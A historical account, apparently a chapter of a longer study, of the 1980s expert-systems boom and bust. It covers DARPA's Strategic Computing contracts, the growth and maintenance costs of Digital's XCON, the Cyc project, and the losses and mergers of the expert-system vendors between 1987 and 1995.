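The contracts were small relative to the program's $1 billion budget. IntelliCorp received $1.3 million in 1984 and another $2.8 million over the next five years, part of it for military applications. Teknowledge started with $1.8 million, and in 1986 its program manager asked for $5.4 million more. If DARPA granted the full request, the two companies' contracts totaled about $11 million, or roughly 1 percent of the budget. The air force's pilot assistant, which consisted mostly of expert systems, adds another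 $22 million. The five smaller contracts and the navy's system would raise the total, but probably not to a large share of the budget.

DARPA's total spending on AI rose much more, from $14 million to $44 million a year once the new money arrived. This included vision, speech and language as well as expert systems.

In the autumn of 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the office that ran these contracts. He had just published a severe review of AI. He argued that when expert systems worked, it was because clever programmers had narrowed the problem, not because of any general principle. If he was right, no one could build a generic expert system. On his first trip to the West Coast he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall and gave each contractor fifteen minutes or less to justify the money. Richard Fikes, who led the work at IntelliCorp, called it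 "Kafkaesque".

Schwartz did not cancel the two contracts, but he told both companies to expect no further support for their shells and less than full funding for the work already under way. They had to deliver whatever they could by the end of fiscal 1990. So DARPA's spending on a general shell fell from a few million dollars a year to nothing in about three years.

Neither Teknowledge nor IntelliCorp delivered the generic system. ABE arrived late, and Teknowledge could not sell it. General Motors, a Teknowledge shareholder, wanted its expert systems in the C programming language, but DARPA would not pay to translate ABE out of Lisp. Fikes left IntelliCorp in October 1987, and the remaining staff each worked on their own part of the new shell without making the parts fit together.

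Schwartz's critics could argue that he cut the work's funding before it had a fair chance, and the small budgets make that hard to rule out. But the goals had begun to shrink before his cuts could have had much effect. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led Teknowledge's project, wrote in a 1987 encyclopedia article that the aim was now 10,000 rules or more, a third of the original number. In the 1992 edition he gave no target for speed, and wrote that the field lacked a theory of how to enlarge a rule-based system while keeping its behaviour intelligible. Faster computers would not have solved that problem. Roland and Shiman conclude that no contractor could have succeeded with what was understood at the time.

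### The land vehicle and the pilot's assistant

Clinton Kelly managed DARPA's work on the self-driving vehicle. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the milestones DARPA set in 1983 called for the vehicle to drive on roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, and across open country at up to 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989. It had to carry all its computers on board and cope with shadows, obstacles and rough ground.

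By mid-1986 fourteen contractors were working on vision for the program. Many were optimistic because of David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*, which proposed a theory of how a brain or computer could build a description of a scene from cues such as shading, texture and edges. Researchers hoped that with enough computing power they could turn the theory into standard software.

The computers in DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle project processed the camera's data, but nobody had an algorithm that interpreted it with anything like human speed and accuracy. When DARPA's planners revised the program in 1987, they dropped the goal of reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993 and the forecast of three-dimensional vision at a trillion instructions a second. The agency abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. Related work on Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicle continued and became a foundation for later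 self-driving research.

The pilot's assistant got further. Its designers divided the job among five expert systems that had to cooperate, for planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft, assessing the situation, choosing tactics and communicating with the pilot. McDonnell Aircraft and Lockheed won the contracts in 1986. Each agreed to pay half the development cost because they hoped for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. Like Ford's investments in the vendors, their spending is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the software.

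In March 1988 Lockheed's system flew a simulated mission in which it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took three hours to compute thirty minutes of flight. This did not worry DARPA's managers, who correctly expected computers to become fast enough within a few years. A second demonstration in November 1989 also went well, and the air force began to prepare the system for real aircraft, but the project ended in about 1991 before the system entered service. The navy got somewhat more use from its part of the program. Developers used ABE to prototype a system that let the commander of the Pacific fleet simulate and compare campaign plans.

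### Speech recognition

DARPA had dropped speech recognition in 1976 for lack of progress. Strategic Computing revived it, aiming to recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker in moderate noise. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon recognised a 1,000-word vocabulary in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy. Roland and Shiman report that 10,000-word systems were running by the end of the program, and that speech was one of the areas where results exceeded the plan. Software for understanding written English also exceeded its targets.

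Speech researchers had switched to statistical methods. Their programs divided English into 48 sounds plus silence and estimated which sound each stretch of a recording was likely to represent. They also used statistics on which words tended to occur together. A program that could not distinguish "right" from "write" by sound could still choose correctly after "turn", because its records contained many examples of "turn right" and few or none of "turn write". Knowledge engineers did not have to interview anyone to obtain such a rule.

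Roland and Shiman judge that extra computing power made a significant difference to speech and language and helped vision least. Expert systems also gained little of what DARPA had hoped for. All of these fields drew on the same program and the same generation of hardware, so comparing them gives better evidence than most about what faster computers could do at the time, although the fields differed in funding and difficulty. The comparison suggests that DARPA's assumption was right about one group of methods and wrong about another, and that nobody could have told which from the progress of the hardware.

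Strategic Computing also paid for several new kinds of parallel machine, and researchers in other fields used some of them. By the early 1990s DARPA had let the program's name lapse and moved the effort to high-performance computing, which was aimed mostly at numerical computation.

### Government money and the regime indicators

These programs add a good deal to the investment indicator, since Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community had all committed large sums by 1984. But the four commitments were not independent judgments that the technology worked. The British, European and American programs were largely reactions to Japan's, and Japan had sent scientists to study American AI for years before drawing up its plan, so each side was partly relying on the other's confidence.

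The amounts are also weak evidence about expert systems in particular. Most of the money went to chips, computers and other kinds of software, and officials had reasons to spend it that would have applied even without expert systems, such as national prestige or the arms race with the Soviet Union.

The evidence on the self-funding indicator points against a new regime. Roland and Shiman write that Teknowledge could never have afforded its work on ABE without DARPA's contract. Its customers paid for custom systems and advice, while the government paid for the next generation of the product. When the contract ran out, Teknowledge disbanded the division that had built ABE and went back to consulting. IntelliCorp still sold its shell, mostly in Europe, but most of its work was again building custom systems for individual clients.

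## What happened as rule bases grew (1981–1989)

DARPA had planned for expert systems with 30,000 rules. XCON, probably the largest rule-based program in commercial use, reached a third of that in 1988, after Digital had spent nearly a decade adding to it. Of all expert systems, XCON gives the best record of what a company gained and paid as its rule base grew.

### XCON's growth after its launch

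Digital's maintenance group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain XCON by itself. By then the program had about 1,000 rules, and it kept growing.

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| September 1979 | 750 |
| About 1981 | 1,000 |
| 1983–84 | 2,500 |
| 1986 | 3,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| September 1988 | 10,129 |

The second and third counts are from Polit, and the fourth is from Bobrow and colleagues. The 1987 count is from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), and the last is from *Configuring the Computer System*, University of Auckland course notes that cite a 1989 article by Digital's staff. The rule base grew from 750 rules to 6,200 in a little under eight years, or about 31 percent a year. The dates from 1983 to 1987 are publication dates, so those counts may be a year or two older than the dates given.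 That would help explain the apparent jump between 1986 and 1987.

Bobrow and colleagues break down 2,500 of the rules that Digital added to XCON. A little under 40 percent, or about 1,000, made major refinements to its knowledge, and another 10 percent improved its output in minor ways. About 35 percent, nearly 900 rules, dealt with new types of computer, including the PDP-11 family, and made no difference to orders for machines that XCON already handled. The remaining 15 percent widened its task, for instance to include laying out cables. So about half of these rules helped XCON do its original job better.

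Digital almost cancelled XCON three times during these years. Bobrow and colleagues blame the word "expert", which led people at the company to expect the program to make no mistakes from its first day.

### Half the rules every year

Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week. Much of this work was needed just to keep XCON as good as it already was, because Digital's product knowledge changed almost as fast. Without updates, the rule base would have been badly out of date within a year.

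New parts were easy to add by comparison. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, counts about 20,000 parts in XCON's database, against 420 in 1980. The number of parts had grown almost fifty-fold and the number of rules eightfold, and Digital had added roughly one rule for every three or four new parts. Keeping the facts about components separate from the rules had worked as McDermott intended. The difficulty came from the rules and how much they depended on each other.

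The Auckland notes include one rule in full. It places a certain kind of disk drive in a cabinet, and it has 14 conditions, nearly twice the average in 1980. Six describe what a person would think of as the problem: the drive, its controller, the cable between them and a free space at the top of a cabinet. Two more restrict the rule to certain computers and cabinets. The other six only make the rule run at the right time. They require, for example, that XCON has already placed all the drives of another type, that it has filled any suitable spaces in a different kind of cabinet, and that it has not yet connected this drive to anything.

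A developer who wanted XCON to fill cabinets in a different order would have to find every rule with conditions like those six. New computers also created work. The rule excludes five VAX models by name, so it would apply by default to any model Digital introduced later, and somebody had to check whether it gave the right answer there.

OPS was partly responsible, because it suits problems in which the order of the rules hardly matters. Configuration needs a definite order, and Neumann reports that XCON's developers had used all sorts of tricks over the years to impose one. Some rules also covered more than one situation, so anyone changing a rule could not be sure what its author had intended. Neumann thought this mismatch between problem and language might be tolerable in a small system but was serious in one as large as XCON. This may understate the problem in small systems. At Stanford,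 people who had not written MYCIN's 450 or so rules had found them hard to modify.

### The rewrite in RIME

By 1987 XCON's performance was satisfactory, but it was becoming harder to change. Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

RIME made the order of work explicit. A developer assigned each rule to a "problem space", which corresponded to one subtask, and could choose a standard method for that subtask. In Neumann's simplified version of one method, the program proposes possible actions, eliminates the unsuitable ones, carries one out, and then checks whether it has reached the goal. RIME supplied the rules that kept these steps in sequence. It also had templates that limited the forms a rule could take, so that different developers would write similar code.

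In the disk-drive example, some rules would propose positions for the drive and others would rule out positions that broke a restriction. A developer who learned of a new restriction would know which group of rules to add it to, without having to work out when every other rule might run.

While Digital was still writing the new version, Soloway and colleagues assessed whether it would be easier to maintain. They could judge whether the design ought to help, but they did not have several years of maintenance records to compare with the old version's. One of them, Bachant, had worked on RIME herself. XCON passed 10,000 rules the following year, so Digital could evidently still extend it. That count does not show that each change had become easier to make, and the rewrite may have inflated it, because splitting a rule that covers several situations produces more rules.

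According to Communications of the ACM, Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems by 1989. At $100,000 a person, a generous estimate, they would have cost $5.9 million a year. Digital claimed that XCON saved it $40 million a year, and even a quarter of that would have more than covered the cost. The number of staff had not obviously grown faster than the number of rules, either. In 1980 a group of 12 looked after 850 rules, about 70 each. In 1989 the 59 staff had more than 10,000 rules in XCON alone, about 170 each, and they maintained other systems as well.

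Few companies had savings large enough to pay for such a group. Digital also had to train its own people, through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. A smaller firm that lost its one knowledge engineer might have waited a year for a replacement.

### What builders knew at the peak

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik worked at Xerox, which built expert systems and sold Lisp machines. Their 1986 article, written while the field was still attracting a lot of money, was unusually frank about the difficulties. They expected a large system to take tens of person-years, and warned that vendors sometimes overstated the power of their shells and underestimated the work that remained.

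Getting knowledge out of experts was slow for several reasons. The best experts were the people an organisation could least spare. Textbooks left out the messy details that experts considered obvious. Experts also disagreed, sometimes without anybody noticing. The oil-services company Schlumberger based its Dipmeter Advisor, a program that interpreted measurements of how rock layers tilt around a borehole, on one expert's knowledge. Its builders learned late in the project that other experts worked in a very different style. For Pride, a program that helped Xerox engineers design the paper path inside a copier, the builders wrote down what several experts knew before they programmed anything. The document had more than 20 closely typed pages, plus over 100 pages of appendices.

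Sometimes the experts did not have enough rules to give. Neumann describes SICONFEX, which Siemens built in 1985 to configure the operating system of its process-control computers. Experts supplied some 200 rules for the three memory regions the operating system used, and the developers had to add many rules of thumb of their own. The finished program was as large as a rule-based system with several thousand rules, although rules were only a minor part of it.

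The programs were also brittle. They could work well within their subject and then fail abruptly just outside it. Bobrow and colleagues explain that human experts handle common cases with specialised knowledge and go back to fundamentals for unusual ones. Most expert systems had no fundamentals to go back to, and their rules often did not specify where they stopped being valid. For example, the central-heating program recommends a new pump when a fuse has blown. Researchers had built a few programs that reasoned from first principles, such as Sophie, which could work out how an electronic device ought to behave and use the same knowledge to find which part had broken. But such programs took very small steps toward solving a large problem, and were usually too slow for real use.

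Everyday common sense was further out of reach. Bobrow and colleagues called it a "tar pit" and advised builders to avoid any task that depended on it or on understanding English or people's intentions. A suitable task took an expert an hour or two. Anything that took a few minutes was probably not worth automating, and anything that took more than a few hours probably needed too much knowledge.

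Expert systems also did not learn from use. A technical editor who sent out the wrong cable might remember the mistake, but XCON would repeat it on every similar order until somebody changed a rule. Knowledge bases therefore lost value quickly when circumstances changed. Xerox researchers spent three months on a prototype, Darn, to help technicians diagnose faults in a computer disk unit that took up 30 to 50 percent of the repair group's resources. By the time the project resumed after a three-month pause, the knowledge base was worthless because the company had replaced the disk unit with one whose single circuit board a technician could simply swap.

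Vendors were learning similar lessons. Teknowledge used to end its presentations with a slide stating that knowledge engineering was more than software engineering. By 1986 it had added "(But not much more.)" to the slide.

### The "Dark Ages" panel of 1984

Some researchers had raised these worries in public two years earlier. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on the danger that expectations had risen too high. The other speakers were Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science; Roger Schank, also of Yale; Ronald Ohlander of DARPA; B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University; and John McDermott, who designed XCON. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the discussion.

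Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing had collapsed because "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Fifth Generation project had gone nowhere, and the Japanese government had given up on computing. In this scenario, every start-up fails and large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest. The backlash is so strong that nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He did not think it was likely, even in a milder form, but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

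Schank thought the press and the public hardly mattered compared with large companies, which were setting up AI groups with people who had read a book or two about the subject. When those groups produced less than their employers had hoped, he expected company presidents to complain to very senior officials, who would then turn against the whole field. Ten years earlier, a colleague had warned him that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years, but he now doubted he could do it in fifty.

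Chandrasekaran criticised the technology. He thought the discovery that knowledge mattered had been a real advance, but that people had only weak theories of what knowledge was and how to use it. They saw a few programs work and concluded that "all it takes is more of the same", with faster computers to run 30,000 rules, the number in DARPA's plan. An official responsible for that plan was on the same panel. Chandrasekaran thought the hard part was analysing how the knowledge in a subject fits together, which was difficult to teach. With the same tools, some people built very interesting systems and others could not.

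Ohlander correctly predicted that computer makers and expert-system companies would soon go through a shakeout. He also thought that enough projects would succeed to keep the government interested and that its funding would probably rise. When an audience member asked whether DARPA might drop AI work again, as it had dropped speech recognition in the 1970s, he put the chances at nil. A little over three years later, DARPA stopped supporting the general shell that Ohlander had commissioned.

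John McDermott doubted that disappointment would make funders leave. He considered mistaken expectations about what AI programs could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects succeeded and how accurate the results would be. In each case he expected people who had been wrong to become better informed and carry on. The business people he met were, if anything, more cautious than he was.

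An audience member then asked for examples of working expert systems other than XCON. McDermott named three from other companies, but he had only been told that they were improving and that their users valued them. Digital had four or five more in use. He expected the list to be much longer in a few years. The surveys of the late 1980s found that it was, but most of the additions were small systems.

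McDermott argued as if disappointed customers would learn and then continue. He did not address the possibility that they might calmly learn that the technology was not worth its price. A man from one of America's fifty largest companies told the panel that his group of four had already started saying "knowledge systems" and was trying to drop the term "AI". He meant this as reassurance, but renaming was also the last step in Drew McDermott's scenario.

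### Tools that would collect the knowledge

The more technical reply to the pessimists was that the bottleneck was temporary. Programs could conduct the slow interviews, and better tools could make rules easier to change. Bobrow and colleagues hoped that experts and users would eventually maintain knowledge bases themselves, without knowledge engineers, using more specialised shells than the ones on sale. A shell for planning, for example, would already contain general facts about time and tasks, such as that a person can be in only one place at once, and would have its own tools for collecting and testing the rest of the knowledge.

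Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Boeing and elsewhere built tools like this in the second half of the 1980s. A tool built for a particular kind of problem could ask an expert sensible questions. But somebody had to understand the problem first, and this was a serious obstacle even for the most experienced teams. XCON's developers wanted a tool that would acquire configuration knowledge, but decided that they did not yet understand XCON's task well enough to design one, even though the program had been doing it every day for years. They regarded RIME partly as groundwork for such a tool.

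Some methods did reduce the labour. In Australia, Paul Compton and a colleague, who had maintained a medical expert system called GARVAN-ES1, proposed "ripple-down rules" in 1988. When the program gets a case wrong, the expert supplies a correction, which the program attaches as an exception to the rule that failed. The correction cannot disrupt other rules, which avoids much of the interaction that caused trouble in XCON. The method suits problems that involve classifying cases one at a time. It helps much less with tasks like configuration, where each decision affects the next.

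Even a perfect tool of this kind would have left a lot of work. In the Dipmeter Advisor, the knowledge base took up 22 percent of the program's memory, the inference engine about 8 percent, and the user interface 42 percent. Memory is only a rough guide to effort, but by that measure a tool that supplied all of the rules automatically would have saved less than a quarter of the work. DARPA was still funding research on the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck long after the boom ended.

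### Cyc

Doug Lenat, who had earlier written programs that made discoveries, proposed to get past the bottleneck by writing down far more knowledge. His Cyc project at MCC set out to record the everyday knowledge that Bobrow and colleagues were advising others to avoid. Lenat expected that after an estimated 2,000 person-years of work, the program would have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers, and to invent new rules of thumb.

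If Cyc had worked, it would have dealt with both brittleness and the lack of learning. An expert system built on Cyc could have fallen back on common sense when its own rules didn't cover a case, and after the crossover point its knowledge would have grown without further interviews. Lenat was betting that performance would jump at some threshold, and he had no smaller system that had crossed one.

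Communications of the ACM dates Cyc to 1983, though the usual starting date is July 1984. It also puts the number of researchers on the project at 400, a figure that better fits the whole of MCC. Over Cyc's ten years there, 400 researchers would have supplied 4,000 person-years, twice what Lenat said he needed to finish.

Cyc did not become able to teach itself by reading, although the private company that took it over from MCC still develops it. According to Communications of the ACM, this was partly because it is difficult to keep one knowledge base consistent. Many common-sense statements are true in one setting and false in another. "People cannot fly" is true of human bodies but false of airline passengers, so a program that stores the statement must also store the setting in which it applies.

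Cyc's knowledge base now has about 30 million rules. Lenat's 2,000 person-years would have allowed eight minutes for each, whereas the builders of SACON, the structural-analysis adviser, spent four hours on each of theirs. So most of Cyc's entries must be much simpler than an expert-system rule, or else programs generated many of them. Either way, the number of rules is little evidence of how near Cyc has come to its goal. Cyc is nearly 3,000 times the size of XCON in 1988, and the threshold Lenat was aiming for has not appeared.

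### What more rules bought

XCON is the best available test of scaling, and the early figures look encouraging. In late 1980, with about 850 rules, it was at fault on roughly a quarter of its orders. By 1986, with about 3,500 rules, it configured over 97 percent of Digital's VAX-11 orders. If the remaining 3 percent were its failures, the failure rate fell by a factor of eight while the number of rules quadrupled. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the improvement was probably large.

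This improvement could not continue, because only about three points were left to gain on VAX-11 orders. XCON then nearly tripled in size, but the new rules could do little for those orders. They were for other machines, a wider task and perhaps the rewrite itself. A program that does one job naturally reaches such a limit, so the number of rules in 1988 was a poor guide to how well XCON performed.

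The work needed for each rule also rose. McDermott's prototype had taken about two hours a rule. Bobrow and colleagues, citing a 1984 article by Bachant and McDermott, say that over 50 person-years went into developing the program from 700 rules to 3,500. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 36 hours for each rule gained, including testing, reprogramming and continual revision of existing rules. A company that wanted a program of XCON's size had to pay for all of that work, and estimates based on prototypes left most of it out. This was a bad sign for anyone who expected the cost of expert systems to fall as they grew, though XCON was still a good investment for Digital. Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it now repaid its development cost every few months.

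The evidence from Digital on generality is mixed. Extending XCON's task to new types of computer took nearly 900 rules, more than the 750 it had started with, which was reasonable given how many more components the PDP-11 had. Digital also had some success with different tasks, where a group of four AI specialists inside the company built two working systems, one to help design chips and one to diagnose hardware faults.

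Each was a separate project, however, and so was XSEL, the assistant for salespeople. XSEL dealt with the same products as XCON, so it had a better chance than almost any other program of benefiting from what XCON's builders had learned. According to Polit, Carnegie Mellon still had to repeat the early stages. XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system, and Digital had to train another group to maintain XSEL.

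## How fast the boom unwound (1987–1995)

In October 1987, the Butler Cox Foundation, a British research service, told its members that expert systems were "a new era of computing". Its report *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) predicted that computers, which had so far automated clerical work, would increasingly automate the work of professional and technical staff. Digital was still adding rules to XCON, but the first Lisp machine maker had filed for bankruptcy six months earlier, and DARPA was about to stop supporting general-purpose shells.

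The boom had no single end date. Some parts of it collapsed within two years, while others were still growing in 1990.

| Part of the boom | High point | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert system" in paper titles at the main American AI research conference | 1982 | Rare by 1984, gone from 1989 |
| The four leading software vendors | 1986 | All four had made losses and cut staff by 1988 |
| Lisp machines | 1986 | Symbolics' product sales fell 45 percent in two years; bankruptcy in 1993 |
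| DARPA's general-purpose shell | 1987 | No new support after 1987; work ended in 1990 |
| Systems listed in a 1987 catalog | 1987 | About a third still thriving in 1992 |
| "Expert systems" in English-language books | Late 1980s | Steep fall in the 1990s |
| Income of all American tool vendors | Still rising in 1989 | The two new leaders merged in 1992 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1991 | Budget halved in 1992; closure planned for 1995 |

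### Losses and layoffs at the vendors

In *Expert systems—the second wave*, Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988) at the research firm Ovum wrote that the industry had been through "a terrible period in 1987-88". All four of the leading American vendors had made losses and cut staff. Most of the British pioneers were also losing money, and many needed some kind of financial rescue. The industry was calmer in continental Europe, where it was younger and where electronics companies such as Siemens and Olivetti, which could absorb the losses, did much of the work. Olivetti preferred to give its tools away to large customers.

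Teknowledge fell furthest. The news service Tech Monitor reported that it lost $6.7 million in a single quarter on sales of $3.8 million, down 31 percent. It cut 60 of its 200 jobs and closed its direct sales operation. The company blamed falling income from shells, the cost of developing and marketing them, and price competition, which forced it to offer its next shell at 35 percent of the planned price. It still had $34 million in working capital and no debt, so it did not cut jobs for lack of cash. Phillips puts its full-year 1988 loss at $10 million on revenue of $14 million.

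The price competition came from programs such as VP-Expert, a shell for personal computers that cost $99. Teknowledge's own personal-computer shell, M.1, had sold for about $12,000. Teknowledge thought the two products similar enough to sue VP-Expert's maker. Ovum's figures show the same pressure on more expensive tools. In 1987, for the first time, single-user tools priced between $3,000 and $10,000 brought in more money than those priced between $30,000 and $100,000. Johnson and colleagues concluded that ordinary large companies would not pay $50,000 a copy for software that served one person. They also thought sales of the $100 shells had disproved the hope that office workers would take up expert systems as they had taken up spreadsheets.

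Prices of finished applications fell even faster. Palladian, a Massachusetts company with several MIT management professors as advisers, charged $136,000 a copy for a program that advised on manufacturing strategy. In 1987 it sold the whole product to the Carnegie Group for $30,000. The Carnegie Group moved the program to the personal computer and charged $4,000. Palladian, which had raised more than $20 million in venture capital, closed in May 1989.

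### From Lisp to C and the mainframe

Most of the early shells were written in Lisp, which few corporate computing departments knew. The data an expert system needed usually sat in databases on mainframes, the large central computers where big companies kept their records. To connect a shell to these databases, a department had to write its own links in Lisp or hire scarce and expensive people who could. Phillips thinks this is one of the main reasons companies built so many systems in the 1980s but put so few into use.

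Teknowledge was the first of the four to act. At the end of 1985 it announced that it would drop Lisp and write its products in C, which ran on almost any computer. The announcement upset much of the AI community. When the Carnegie Group and similar companies later rushed to rewrite their tools, they removed a main reason for buying a Lisp machine. Tech Monitor connected this with Symbolics' decision to lay off 160 people, 17 percent of its workforce.

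Inference lost business to one of its own customers because its shell, ART, ran on Lisp machines. NASA wanted to use ART for software in the space shuttle's control centre, but needed it to run on a personal computer. NASA's staff wrote their own version, called CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply to anyone who wanted it. Inference then moved ART to almost every common type of computer, including, by 1989, personal computers, IBM mainframes and Digital's VAX.

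INPUT (1989) ranked the reasons customers gave for choosing a shell. Having a mainframe version came first, ahead of technical superiority. Low cost tied for last, which suggests that many large companies had stopped choosing shells on price once prices had fallen. INPUT described the customers' future plans as "uncertain".

Changing languages did not guarantee survival, since Teknowledge switched first and did worst. Companies that had never depended on Lisp had a much easier time.

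Neuron Data was one of these. Patrick Perez, who had helped launch the Apple Macintosh in Europe, founded it in 1984 with two AI programmers, Jean-Marie Chauvet and Alain Rappaport. They wrote its shell in C from the start, first for the Macintosh, which the established vendors regarded as little better than a toy. Neuron Data moved the shell to other computers and eventually had more than ten thousand licensees.

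### What became of the four

Teknowledge merged around the end of 1988 with American Cimflex, which sold computer systems to manufacturers and had financial troubles of its own. The merged company kept losing money until Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's work for DARPA, took over in 1993. It was profitable by the end of 1994.

By 1989 the Carnegie Group had never made a profit. Under a new president it then had eight profitable quarters in a row, mostly from writing custom software, but it still depended on a few clients. In 1992 it lost its defence work, which had brought in 40 percent of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff. It went public in 1995, and the British firm Logica bought it in 1998 for $35 million.

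Inference survived from 1988 to 1990 on its consulting unit, which brought in most of the revenue and all of the profit. IntelliCorp did best for a while, earning almost $1 million in 1989 on revenue of $22 million, more than twice its 1985 revenue. But it never had another profitable year in the period Phillips covers.

### A market that grew without its leaders

Paul Harmon's newsletter for early 1990, published by Cutter Information Corp., gives the most detailed picture of the whole American market. Harmon called his method "less than scientific". He asked vendors for their sales, talked to selected customers, checked his notes of the year's conversations and adjusted the numbers until they roughly agreed. He did not believe any single figure but trusted the general picture. Vendors were more reluctant than usual to help, partly because several had had a worse year than they expected.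 Harmon also gave lectures and had helped some vendors develop training, so he had reasons to want the field to do well.

His estimates of the vendors' income, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

| Source of income | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools for PCs and Macintoshes | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Mainframe tools | 11 | 22 | 40 |
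| Lisp-based tools | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Tools for specific tasks | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Consulting | 20.3 | 24.2 | 32.6 |
| Total | 87.8 | 104.7 | 131.1 |

The total rose 19 percent in 1989. Mainframe tools supplied $11 million of the $13 million increase in tool sales. Income from small tools fell by two-fifths even though sales of VP-Expert doubled, because VP-Expert was so cheap and many copies went to schools.

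The table seems to contain two errors. The 1990 column adds up to $141.1 million, $10 million more than the printed total. Harmon's text also puts sales of mid-sized tools at $23.5 million in 1988 and about $30 million in 1989, but the table gives those amounts for 1989 and 1990, probably because someone entered them a year late. If the text is right, total income in 1989 was about $113 million and growth was about 27 percent. Ovum's estimates of the market were about twice Harmon's, which he attributed to discounts and company-wide licences.

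In all of these versions, the market grew in the two years after the leading firms ran into trouble. It grew more slowly than the rate of over 30 percent a year that Johnson and colleagues had forecast, and far more slowly than the roughly 60 percent that the 1986 forecasts implied.

The main winner was Aion, founded in 1984 by two men who had each worked at IBM for 23 years. Like Teknowledge's shell, Aion's descended from EMYCIN, but it ran on both personal computers and IBM mainframes. A customer could buy one mainframe copy and many cheaper copies for the staff who wrote the rules. By early 1990 Aion had 185 employees. Its closest rival, AICorp, had 125. AICorp had started in 1975 with software that let people query a database in ordinary English.

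### "The AI winter is over"

Harmon wrote that "the AI winter is over" and expected the vendors with successful products to enjoy some prosperous years. He predicted that Aion's sales would pass $30 million by the end of 1990, and that 1991 and 1992 would be better still.

For a few months events seemed to prove him right. In June 1990 AICorp raised $21.4 million in a public share sale that valued the company at $80 million. Harmon had expected AICorp and Aion to compete fiercely for several years, but in June 1992 they agreed to merge. The new company, Trinzic, moved into data warehousing, which means collecting a company's records in one place for analysis. Platinum Technology, a larger firm in that business, acquired it in 1995.

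IntelliCorp ran into serious trouble sooner. In 1990 it bought a different kind of programming tool, KAPPA, and began to play down KEE, its Lisp shell. Customers were unsure which product had a future and stopped buying. In August 1991 the chief executive arranged to sell the company for $34 million, but the deal collapsed after the buyer announced an unexpected loss that November.

Harmon's record should have made him more careful. He scored his eleven general predictions for 1989 as eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. He left his five forecasts of unit sales out of the score, and four of them had been too high. He was more accurate about customers, who were still building systems, than about the companies that supplied them.

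### What happened to the systems themselves

Working systems were becoming more common just as the vendors were shrinking. In the second quarter of 1988 Ovum contacted 29 banks in the United States and Europe at the forefront of expert systems, and found programs in operation at 19. It studied 12 of those more closely, and at least seven had gone into operation in the previous year. Banque Hervet, in France, had cut the time to decide on a small-business loan from ten days to an hour and a half. Before mid-1987, Ovum had often found that a system described as operational was still on trial.

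Gill (1995), in *Early Expert Systems*, followed an earlier group of programs over a longer period. He began with a 1987 catalog of commercial applications, located an important subset of them through a telephone survey, and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992 about a third were still thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

If "thriving" means surviving, this is a loss of about 20 percent a year (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and half of the systems would have fallen out of use in a little over three years. The true rate could be lower, because a program in modest use might not count as thriving, or higher, because a telephone survey may miss companies that had closed or where nobody remembered the program. Ordinary business programs also fall out of use, and without their survival rate it is hard to say how much of the loss was peculiar to expert systems.

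Gill found that the systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, or because the company could not keep the developers, handled the change from development to maintenance badly, or shifted its priorities. Poor technical performance and failure to meet economic goals were less important.

Other accounts blame the technology. Senator holds that people came to see expert systems as a failed technology because the programs were brittle, could not learn and cost a lot to maintain. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst who followed the vendors in the 1980s puts the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules first among the technical reasons for the industry's failure. An engineer who had competed against rule-based programs for diagnosing computer network faults in the mid-1990s recalled in a comment there that the best of them could handle only a couple of network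 changes per second. He also recalled that they gave absurd answers to problems slightly outside their knowledge. He worked for a rival, but his description matches what expert-system builders had said about brittleness ten years before.

The two explanations overlap. Two of Gill's four factors, the loss of developers and the difficult move to maintenance, concern upkeep. About half of XCON's rules changed every year, so a company that lost the developer of a similar program would soon have had a program that was badly out of date. A manager would have recorded the loss as a staffing problem, but it was serious because the program could not update itself.

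Gill's findings count against brittleness as the main reason working systems disappeared. However, a program too brittle to use would seldom have been listed in a catalog of commercial applications. Johnson and colleagues complained in 1988 that too many projects still ended without an operational system of any value. Brittleness probably did most of its damage before systems went into use, while upkeep was the bigger problem afterward.

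Some systems failed for reasons that had little to do with either. Applied Expert Systems, a company near Boston, sold PlanPower, which advised financial planners on their clients' investments. Travelers Insurance was its main customer. When changes to American tax law eliminated many tax shelters, Travelers gave up that business, and Applied Expert Systems' annual revenue dropped from $8 or $9 million to $2 million "in a day".

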